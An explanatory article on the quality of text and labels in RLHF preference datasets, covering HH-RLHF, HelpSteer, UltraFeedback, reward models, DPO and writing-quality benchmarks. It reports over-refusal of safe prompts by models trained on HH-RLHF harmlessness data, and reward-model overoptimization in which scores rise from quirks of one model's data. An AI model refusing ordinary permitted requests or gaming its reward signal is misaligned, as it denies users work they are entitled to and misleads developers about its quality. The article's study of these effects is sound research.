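# Measuring the quality of text and labels in RLHF preference datasets

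## What a preference dataset contains and what a model learns from it

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person or an AI system preferred. Developers use these comparisons late in the training of a language model, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By then the model already writes fluently and follows instructions, and the comparisons steer it towards the answers people want. Comparisons are useful because many requests have no single right answer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of an online course on the method, gives two examples: judging which poem is better and which tone is kinder.

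HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, contains a pair of responses to a prompt asking what to buy a dog for Christmas. The first suggests talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs. The second recommends a large dog bed, some toys and perhaps a throw pillow. The person who labelled the pair chose the first. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the pair from an audit in which all eight scoring models scored the second response higher.

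The label marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. These terms describe only the label, so a rejected response can be the better one, as it almost certainly is here. The annotator may have clicked the wrong button or liked the joke. The dataset doesn't record the reason, and training would treat the label as correct.

### Three draws

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a dataset as a product of three probabilities. With *x* for the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ for the responses and *ℓ* for the label:

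$$\Pr(x, y_1, y_2, \ell) = \Pr(x)\cdot\Pr(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\cdot\Pr(\ell \mid y_1, y_2, x)$$

Dataset builders first sample prompts, often from what annotators or users type. They then sample two responses to each prompt, usually from language models, and finally collect a label for the pair. Any one of these steps can go wrong even if the other two are sound.

One such failure is having too few prompts, which extra comparisons do not fix. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published training recipe, describes a test on a dataset with four responses per prompt. Pairing the responses in more ways raised the number of comparisons from 64,000 to 383,000 without adding prompts. On average, models trained on the larger set performed about the same as those trained on the smaller one. Adding new prompts did improve performance.

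The way responses are sampled can cause a less obvious problem. If the strongest model in the pool always writes in one style and the weakest in another, a model trained on the labels could learn to judge style instead of quality. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *UltraFeedback* by sampling from 17 models, including several sizes of the same family, so that the same style would appear at different levels of quality.

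*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF often preferred responses with broken web links, even though they had been told that lying is not helpful.

In a conversation, earlier responses also affect later ones. An HH-RLHF conversation typically supplies about four comparisons, and the response the crowdworker picks in each becomes part of the context for the next. For the harmlessness half of the data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful response, so these conversations became more harmful as they went on. Bai and colleagues came to believe that asking for the more harmful response had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others against it.

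### Good text, good labels and informative pairs

Text quality is how good a prompt or response is by a stated criterion, judged on its own. Label quality is how reliably the label identifies the better response by that criterion. One can easily be high while the other is low. A label can be correct when both responses are poor, if it picks the slightly better one, and no better than random when both are excellent. In the dog pair, the rejected response is adequate but the label is wrong.

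How much a model can learn from a pair depends on how the two responses differ. Movva and colleagues give the example of secular and traditional values. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, even careful labelling can't reveal which values the annotators prefer. The responses in the dog pair differ in whether they answer the question, so a model trained on the wrong label learns a definite but mistaken preference.

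Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tried to measure this property. They converted each response into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and measured how similar the two embeddings in each pair were. HH-RLHF had many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback, the dataset of Cui and colleagues. They then trained scoring models on only the dissimilar pairs and compared them with models trained on a random sample of the same size. Using dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference for models with a billion or more. These models are small and old by present standards. The similarity measure is also coarse, because two solutions to a sum can have almost identical embeddings even when one is right and the other is wrong by a single digit.

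### From labels to scores

A label says which response won, and training needs a quantity to adjust. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score *r* and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

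Equal scores give a 50% chance. A difference of 1.39 gives 80%, because *e* to the power 1.39 is about 4, and odds of four to one are a probability of 80%. Doubling the difference gives 94%.

Since only the difference enters the formula, adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two scoring functions imply exactly the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. Comparisons therefore cannot show how good a response is in absolute terms, and a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first response is better.

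A reward model is a neural network that learns to produce these scores. Developers usually start from the language model itself and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

Here *y_c* is the chosen response, *y_r* is the rejected one, 𝔼 is an average over the dataset, and σ is the function 1/(1 + *e*^−Δ) used above to turn score differences into probabilities. The reward gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, which is the quantity inside the brackets of σ.

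With this loss, a wrong label on an easy pair pushes the scores harder than the right label would. Suppose a half-trained reward model already scores the bed and toys 1.39 points above asking the dog. The loss on this pair would be 0.22 if the label agreed, but it is 1.61 with the label as it stands. The push on the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response the label rejects, so it is 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, which is four times as large.

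The loss also doesn't depend on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. The HH-RLHF interface recorded strength of preference, but Bai and colleagues used it only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

They also checked whether the predicted probabilities were accurate. For reward models trained only on the helpfulness data, crowdworkers chose the higher-scored response at very nearly the rate the formula gives for each score difference. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. This is good evidence that the Bradley-Terry assumption was workable for that data, but not that the labels were right, since a reward model that predicts crowdworkers' choices accurately will also predict their preference for dead links.

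### From scores to a language model

In the original form of RLHF, the language model writes new responses to prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Training also applies a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Without this penalty, the language model could start producing kinds of text that were absent from the reward model's training comparisons, where a high score means little.

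Bai and colleagues tested how far reward model scores could be trusted. They split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, then trained a language model against the first and scored its outputs with both. The two models' scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that the first model gave higher scores than the second, so part of the apparent progress came from quirks of the first model's half of the data.

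Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model which best satisfies the RLHF objective already contains the scores. Up to the constant that cancels in any comparison, a response's score is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began, where β sets the strength of the penalty on drifting. Putting this expression into the reward model loss gives the DPO loss:

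$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability under the frozen starting model. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. As with the reward model, the update is larger when the model ranks the pair opposite to the label. The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, and DPO has since become a standard method for open models.

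Weak writing in the chosen responses is a more direct concern with DPO than with a reward model, because DPO trains the language model on the responses in the dataset. When a reward model is used, those responses train only the reward model, and the language model learns from text it has just written.

### The datasets that recur

Most leading AI companies do not disclose their comparisons, as Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, point out. Published research therefore leans on a handful of open datasets, whose labels come from very different places:

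- HH-RLHF (2022). Crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's models and chose by their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful". It has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.
- UltraFeedback (2023). GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored four responses to each of 63,967 prompts from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The pairs come from comparing the scores.
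- The HelpSteer series (2023–2025), from the chip company NVIDIA. Human annotators supplied all the labels. In the latest, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe, three to five people judged each of some 40,000 comparisons on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other.
- MultiPref. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, collected both human and AI labels for the same pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two people with a relevant graduate degree labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons.
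- PKU-SafeRLHF (2024). Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, combined human and AI annotation to produce 166,800 comparisons, many with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- LMArena votes. Visitors to a public website type their own prompts and vote between the responses of two models.
- TuluDPO (2024), the comparisons from the Tulu 3 recipe. For most of it GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rated four responses on four qualities. The response with the best average became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring response the rejected one. The version for an 8-billion-parameter model has 271,409 pairs.

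Neither UltraFeedback nor TuluDPO relies on human labels, so the "human feedback" in the name RLHF is a loose description. TuluDPO also takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback, so the datasets are not all independent.

The choice of preference dataset affects how well the trained model performs. Djuhera and colleagues used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on several datasets, keeping the training settings fixed. Its average score over 14 benchmarks was 50.1 before this training, 50.4 after training on HelpSteer, 51.4 on UltraFeedback and 54.0 on TuluDPO. The datasets ranked in the same order for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But they differ in size and subject as well as label quality, so the ranking alone doesn't show which of these was responsible.

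### What a reward model benchmark measures

Training a language model on every candidate dataset takes a lot of compute. It takes less to train a reward model on each dataset and test it on comparisons whose right answers are already known. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) is the test most often used in the literature. Each item in its core set has a prompt, a response that people have verified as better, and one verified as worse, for instance because of a bug in the code or a false statement. The reward model scores both responses, and its accuracy is the share of items on which the better one scores higher. Random guessing would get 50%. The items cover ordinary chat, deliberately tricky chat, safety and reasoning.

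High scores on RewardBench are now weak evidence that a reward model is good. By 2025 the best models exceeded 95%, and Wang and colleagues noted that layout alone could identify the correct solution in some mathematics items, because correct solutions put their result in a box and incorrect ones put it after a heading. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor built mostly from unpublished human prompts. Most items require the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% on them. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original.

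Even a sound benchmark tests only the reward model, not the language model it will be used to train. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse language models after RLHF. RewardBench 2 predicts downstream performance better, but Malik and colleagues still found that performance can fall sharply when the reward model and the language model are built on different base models, regardless of the reward model's score.

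## Deciding what makes one response better than another

Whether a label is right depends on the standard for what makes one response better than another, and dataset builders set that standard in different ways. The simplest way is to leave it to the annotators. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

An overall judgment is quick to give, and it lets annotators weigh qualities that nobody thought to list. But the dataset records only which response won. If annotators keep choosing the longer response, the labels can't show whether they valued the extra information or just the length, and a reward model may learn that longer is better. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason for asking annotators about specific attributes instead.

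### Scoring separate attributes

For HelpSteer, about 200 trained and tested contractors in the United States rated each response by itself, from 0 to 4, on five attributes:

- Helpfulness: how far the response gives the user what they wanted.
- Correctness: whether the facts are right and nothing the prompt asked for is missing.
- Coherence: whether the response is clear, consistent and free of repetition.
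- Complexity: from language a child can follow (0) to writing that takes an expert (4).
- Verbosity: from as short as possible (0) to particularly long (4), given what the prompt calls for.

The guidelines describe every level of every attribute. A correctness score of 3, for instance, allows a small omission but no false information. Annotators also saw labelled examples. In one, the task is a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response only copies the passage's opening sentence. Although the response is perfectly clear and scores 4 for coherence, it scores 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness.

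The other two responses in the example are proper summaries. Both score 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and their ratings differ only by one point for complexity. But one of them attributes eye damage especially to "prolonged exposure", which is not in the passage. A careful reader could prefer the other for that reason, but the ratings don't reflect this difference.

In HelpSteer, the other four attributes account for 73% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness correlates most strongly with helpfulness (0.85), followed by coherence (0.63), while complexity and verbosity are both around 0.25. The remaining 27% of the variation could come from qualities that the four attributes miss or from inconsistent ratings, since only one person rated each response.

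The list of useful attributes also changes as models improve. The follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used stronger models to write the responses. Coherence then averaged 3.64 out of 4, and its correlation with helpfulness fell to 0.50, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose to 0.94. When nearly every response is coherent, coherence scores are of little use for deciding which one is better.

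In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave each response four scores, including one for truthfulness, and a short rationale with each score. A common conversion into comparisons uses only the average of the four scores and labels the response with the highest average as chosen. Truthfulness then counts for exactly a quarter of the total, so a response with 2 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else averages 4.25 and beats a response with 4 throughout. Readers can still inspect the separate scores, but the label doesn't show that the less truthful response won.

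### How the weights choose the winner

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A gives a time of ten minutes from when the water boils. Response B has three paragraphs on how egg proteins set, gives a range of nine to twelve minutes, and doesn't specify whether to start timing in cold or boiling water. An annotator following the HelpSteer guidelines might score these invented responses as follows.

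| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 4 | 3 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0 | 3 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 3 |
| Average with equal weights | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 4 | 3 |

B wins if all the attributes are weighted equally, but A wins if only helpfulness counts. The annotator's scores are the same in both cases, so more careful labelling could not have settled which response is better. Equal weighting is a poor choice here because complexity and verbosity describe a response without measuring how good it is. A verbosity score of 4 means the response is very long, so adding it to the total rewards length directly.

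HelpSteer2 used two rules at different stages. To turn its human ratings into comparisons for DPO, Wang and colleagues took the response with the higher helpfulness score as the chosen one and dropped ties, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,000 training pairs. To rank new responses with a reward model, they used a weighted sum:

$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

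This gives A a score of 7.6 and B a score of 6.15. The two rules can still disagree when a response is pleasing but wrong, but this should be uncommon because helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. The weights came from a search for the values that best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts, so this definition of "better" depends partly on that benchmark.

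### Written rules for trade-offs

A rubric can rank qualities by priority instead of adding up their scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gave annotators a ranked list of characteristics, with following the prompt's instructions first, and told them to favour the higher-ranked characteristic whenever two conflicted. Under this rule, polish can't make up for an ignored instruction, whereas enough of it can under a weighted sum. Annotators must still judge whether two responses follow the instructions equally well before moving to the next characteristic.

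Rules can also differ by task. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark down responses in the wrong language, and to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts. A model trained only on the science and mathematics comparisons scored 66.7% on the same test, despite having fewer comparisons to learn from. Wang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the attention to comments and style. If they are right, labels that follow the instructions may still be unsuitable for a developer who only wants working code.

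### What the answer scale records

When there are many responses, rating each one takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Four responses need four ratings or six comparisons, and ten need ten ratings or 45 comparisons. But a scale from 0 to 4 is coarse, so two responses with the same score can still differ in quality.

HelpSteer2-Preference makes it possible to check ratings against direct comparisons, because annotators rated both responses and then compared them. They chose from six answers, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") through −1 and 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"). Wang and colleagues left out zero, which would have meant a tie, to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences. HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same scale.

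Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had an overall preference for one response. Wang and colleagues read this as evidence that comparisons pick up distinctions that ratings miss, but some of these preferences must be due to chance. Three to five people judged each pair, and the overall preference is the rounded average of the three most similar answers. If three indifferent annotators each pick "slightly better" for a random side, all three will agree a quarter of the time. If five do so, at least three will always agree, so the pair will always be recorded as having a preference even though no annotator has one.

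Averaging can also produce a tie that no annotator could choose. Two answers of −1 and one of 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to 0. This was the result for 22% of the pairs, and Wang and colleagues left those out of reward model training. Such a split could equally come from three people who saw no difference and guessed, or from three who saw the same difference but disagreed about whether it was an improvement. Forced choices look the same in both cases. A tie option would help tell them apart, but tired annotators might overuse it.

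Annotators can decline to choose by selecting "Neither response is valid" when both responses are so bad that naming a winner is pointless. HelpSteer2-Preference discarded only that annotator's judgment, whereas HelpSteer3-Preference removes the whole pair if even one annotator selects this option. This keeps meaningless labels out of the data, but it also leaves a reward model with fewer examples for learning to distinguish a bad response from a worse one.

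Strength of preference is useful in training if the loss takes account of it. One method multiplies the usual Bradley-Terry loss by the strength *m*, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,m\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A "much better" pair then has three times as much influence on the scores as a "slightly better" one with the same reward gap. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this weighting raised RewardBench accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%. Another method, which puts *m* inside the brackets so that strong preferences require a larger reward gap, left accuracy at 91.5%. The gain is small, and top models have since come close to the maximum score on this benchmark.

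Weighting by strength also assumes that "much better" means the same thing to every annotator. In HelpSteer3-Preference, ratings cluster around −2 and 2 for the general, science and code comparisons, but around 0 for the multilingual ones. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have trained its annotators to express stronger preferences. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality. If annotator training explains the difference, the weighted loss gives one company's comparisons more influence even though they are no more reliable.

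### Writing quality

Attributes and rubrics work best where there is something to check, such as a fact or an instruction, and the quality of prose offers much less to check. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) showed a language model a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, next to the model's own paragraph about a similar restaurant scene. The model chose its own paragraph, citing its emotional depth and calling Ernaux's descriptions literal, reasons that would each look sensible in a rubric.

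To test this more widely, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five datasets into the Writing Quality benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs of texts, each with a human judgment of which is better written. Experts judged the pairs in four of the datasets, and visitors to LMArena judged those in the fifth. The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose the same text as the human judge. It covers two AI judges (general language models prompted to choose between responses), the commercial AI-text detector Pangram, and the reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained. Random guessing would score 50.

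| Dataset | Pairs | What is compared | GPT-4o | o3 | Pangram | Their reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | human and AI text | 7.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Art or Artifice | 144 | mixed | 56.2 | 85.4 | 72.6 | 80.6 |
| LAMP-test | 1,206 | AI drafts and expert edits | 37.8 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 72.6 |
| Style Mimic | 300 | two human texts | 47.7 | 67.5 | 47.3 | 67.3 |
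| LMArena | 1,959 | two AI texts | 55.4 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Average of the five | 4,729 | | 40.9 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 74.3 |

Most of the general judges did no better than guessing. OpenAI's o1 scored 51.7% and DeepSeek-R1 46.0%, and only o3 was clearly above chance. GPT-4o did worse than chance because it nearly always chose the AI text over the human one, and showing it five solved examples raised its average only to 54.3%. Skywork, a reward model that scored 93% on RewardBench, scored 60.5% on this test. These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are not a guide to how a current model would do.

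Professional writers improved AI-written paragraphs, producing 1,282 pairs of a draft and its edited version, with a quality score from 1 to 10 for each. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained the reward model on 1,000 of these pairs, treating the edited version as the chosen response. Nobody had to define good writing first, because the writers' edits showed what they meant by it. But the range of examples is narrow, since the edited paragraphs are still mostly AI-written and the pairs contain no writing that was good from the start.

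The headline accuracy of 74.3% counts each dataset equally, and weighting by the number of pairs lowers it to about 70%. Synthetic Mirror also inflates it. The detector Pangram gets every pair there right by spotting which text is human, so the reward model could be doing the same. Without that dataset, the weighted accuracy is about 61%. The 67.3% on Style Mimic is better evidence that the model learned something about quality, since both texts in each pair are human and detecting AI text doesn't help. On the LMArena votes, which make up over 40% of the benchmark, the model does no better than chance. Those votes may be noisy, or the public may want something different from what professional writers want.

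A new test with nine writers, recruited through leading American creative writing programmes, gave more direct support. GPT-4o and a Llama model drafted 100 pieces of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. A second model, trained on the writers' edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The writers then ranked the draft, a random revision and the picked revision without knowing which was which. The picked revision had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft.

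Overall, the writers and the reward model agreed on 66% of comparisons, and on 72.2% when the two texts' scores were more than a point apart. A single writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. A developer could use such a model to identify the clearly weaker texts in a dataset, but it is unreliable for choosing between texts with similar scores.

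Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried to extend the scale to excellent human writing by adding 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 by creative writing students, each scored 7.5, to the training data. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. It gave early-2025 language models medians of 4.8 to 6.6 when prompts contained little detail. They infer that the model generalises, because most of the authors it scored were not in its training data. But the added paragraphs were all human-written and had high scores, so a model that had only learned to tell human from AI text would produce a similar gap.

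### Trying to define slop

"Slop" is a popular name for low-quality AI text, and it would be a convenient label if readers agreed on what it covers. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people who work in writing, language technology, philosophy and related fields to define it. They grouped the answers into seven faults: low information density, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, poor structure, incoherence and the wrong tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, said whether each text was slop, and highlighted the faults.

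The editors barely agreed on the overall verdict. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between −0.12 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. A second statistic, which is more reliable when one answer is much more common, ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. Yet in the news articles they often highlighted the same passages, with overlaps of 64% to 80%, so they could agree on which sentences were weak and still disagree on whether those sentences spoiled the piece.

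Which flaws matter most also depends on the text's purpose. Factual errors and poor structure best predicted whether the search answers were judged to be slop, while tone, coherence, relevance and density mattered more for news.

GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini did no better at predicting the verdicts, with kappas between −0.01 and 0.03. They were far more lenient than the editors, calling 3% to 8% of texts slop, while the editors did so for roughly a third. These results can't show that the models were worse judges than people, because the editors agreed with one another hardly any better.

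A year later, *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) avoided the problem of agreement by measuring only what a program can count. It tested 18 recent models on 112 everyday writing tasks, with up to ten attempts at each, and scored the results from 0 to 100 on four patterns: running over the requested length, starting repeated attempts with the same five words, writing paragraphs of unusually even length, and overusing certain constructions such as the em dash. The baseline for the last two was human emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages from before ChatGPT. If six out of ten attempts at a task open identically, for example, the task scores 56 for repetition rather than 60, because the scale is adjusted so that ten different openings score 0.

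The overall score combines these four measures with fixed weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, and a lower score is better. Kimi K2.6 had the best score, 21.1, while Mistral Large had the worst, 40.6, and Claude Fable 5 the second worst, 35.6. Because Roongta and colleagues chose the weights themselves, they recalculated the ranking with 500 random sets of weights. Mistral Large stayed worst in 97% of them and Kimi K2.6 stayed best in 58%, but none of the sets reproduced the full original ranking.

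They also could not show that the score matches what readers dislike. Its correlation with votes on which of two texts was sloppier was −0.12, where a strong match would be close to −1, but there were too few votes to rule out either a moderate match or none. A test with Pangram was uninformative because it labelled all 18 sampled texts as fully AI-written. The individual counts are still useful for describing a dataset, for example by showing that its chosen responses contain many em dashes. However, the opener count needs several responses from the same model to the same prompt, which most preference datasets don't have.

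### Can quality be written down before labelling?

Specifying quality in advance lets people check the labels against the specification. There is also some evidence that the attributes carry information. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the HelpSteer ratings, then repeated the training, leaving out a different attribute each time. Leaving out correctness lowered the model's score the most, from 7.54 to 6.92 out of 10 on a set of general questions. But more detail doesn't always help. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, a reward model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, slightly above the 92.4% of one trained on all five attributes.

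The opposing view is that readers recognise quality more reliably than they can describe it, so the only way to learn their standard is to ask them to choose between responses or edit them. The reward model trained on edits supports this view, because it predicted writers' choices in a new test without any written definition of quality. But its failure on the LMArena votes shows that a standard learned from one group of readers may not hold for another, and when the two groups disagree, there is no written definition to consult.

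The copy-editors' results suggest that each view is right about a different part of the problem. People agree fairly well on where a text goes wrong, and a rubric can list those faults. But they disagree on how much each fault matters, which a rubric can't settle. It therefore makes sense to give annotators a rubric for what they can check, such as facts, instructions and language, to record those judgments separately, and to ask for an overall choice as well. The people making that choice should resemble the model's intended users. Chakrabarty and colleagues' nine writers ranked product marketing as well as fiction, and trained writers may admire qualities in an advertisement that don't help a shopper.

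## Scoring the prompts and responses

A label compares two responses, so it can be correct even when both are bad. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user claims to be a detective who wants to frame someone for a murder, and suggests a homeless man with no alibi. One response asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead. The other suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The crowdworker defensibly judged the first response less harmful. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) gives this pair as an example of an "illusion of choice". The dataset presents the first response as harmless, but it only had to be less harmful than the other. Detecting such pairs requires scoring each response on its own.

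### What the harmless responses look like

Chehbouni and colleagues took a random tenth of the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, about 4,200, and read the response labelled harmless in each. They sorted these responses into three groups:

- Acceptable (11.8%): the model refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful.
- Unhelpful (44.5%): the response is harmless only because the model failed. It is nonsense, repeats the question, or claims not to understand.
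- Harmful (43.7%): the response answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion, and won only because the alternative was worse.

The chosen response is a poor example to learn from in almost nine cases out of ten, even though nearly all of these labels could be correct. One reason is that these conversations grew more harmful as they went on, so later responses followed more harmful text.

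The overall shares are more reliable than the category of any single response. Most conversations had only one reader, but the team read 400 a second time. Kappa between the two readings was a moderate 0.50, but the totals hardly changed: 184 and 183 unhelpful responses, 162 and 170 harmful, 54 and 60 acceptable. The categories also fit some conversations poorly. A few crowdworkers asked innocent questions, such as what the model would write in alphabet soup, and an ordinary answer to these is neither a refusal nor a warning. This may have made the acceptable share look smaller than it is.

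To find out what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models to imitate the chosen responses, then trained them further with DPO. They tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Safe prompts, trained on helpfulness data only | Safe prompts, trained on all data | Unsafe prompts, trained on helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts, trained on all data |
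|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 | 33.7 | 0.1 | 61.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 | 16.0 | 1.4 | 44.2 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 62.5 |

The harmlessness data made the models refuse far more unsafe prompts, as intended, but also many safe ones. The test counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and the models had learned to apologise for not understanding, so some of these refusals were really expressions of confusion. When the prompt asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on all the data responded that it did not understand the question and asked the user to rephrase it, while the version trained only on helpfulness data gave an answer. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs of the GPT-2 model trained on all the data, compared with 0.1% for the helpfulness version. This difference would be expected if the models were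 copying the unhelpful responses that make up 44.5% of the chosen ones.

Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. The GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" and 88% of those containing "Hispanic", but only 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". Terms such as "young" and "old" are more common in the helpfulness prompts, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness prompts. To test whether the prompts were responsible, Chehbouni and colleagues removed every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms. Refusals of safe prompts fell to 23.2% for GPT-2 and 21.4% for OPT, but rose slightly to 17.2% for Pythia. The choice of prompts therefore seems to explain part of the problem, at least for GPT-2 and OPT.

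All three models date from 2019 to 2023. Chehbouni and colleagues chose old models because they had no extensive safety training, so their behaviour was easier to attribute to the dataset. A current model that already refuses harmful requests well might learn less from the bad examples.

One remedy is to record an absolute judgment of each response alongside the comparison. In BeaverTails, another safety dataset, annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and then ranked the responses. About 45% of the preferred responses are also harmful, but they are labeled as such, so a developer can decide what to do with them.

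### Six kinds of score

Reading every response is too slow for a dataset with hundreds of thousands of pairs, so developers also use automatic scores. The table lists the main options, including two that don't rate responses but are useful for screening pairs.

| Score | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | A prompt, one response and written guidelines | A category, or a rating for each attribute |
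| AI judge's rating | The same, in the form of a prompt to a language model | A rating, often with a short reason |
| Reward model score | A prompt and one response | A number with no fixed zero |
| Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) | A prompt, one response and a language model's token probabilities | A ratio, usually below 1 |
| Prompt quality rating | A prompt alone | A grade, such as "very poor" to "excellent" |
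| Response similarity | Two responses to the same prompt | A number that is highest for identical texts |

Human ratings come closest to measuring what developers want to know, but they are slow to collect and people apply the guidelines differently. Raters in the HH-RLHF audit reached only moderate agreement, even with just three broad categories.

AI judges are much cheaper, but their coarse scales produce ties. Djuhera and colleagues point out that GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback the same score, in which case the choice between them was arbitrary.

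Reward models rarely produce exact ties because their scores are continuous, but they reproduce whatever their training comparisons rewarded. Their scores also aren't comparable across prompts, so a filter that discards every response below a fixed score may remove certain kinds of prompt instead of bad responses. Ranking responses to the same prompt avoids this problem.

IFD is based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model's loss *L* on a response is the average of −log *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token, and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. IFD compares the loss on response *y* with and without the prompt *x*:

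$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

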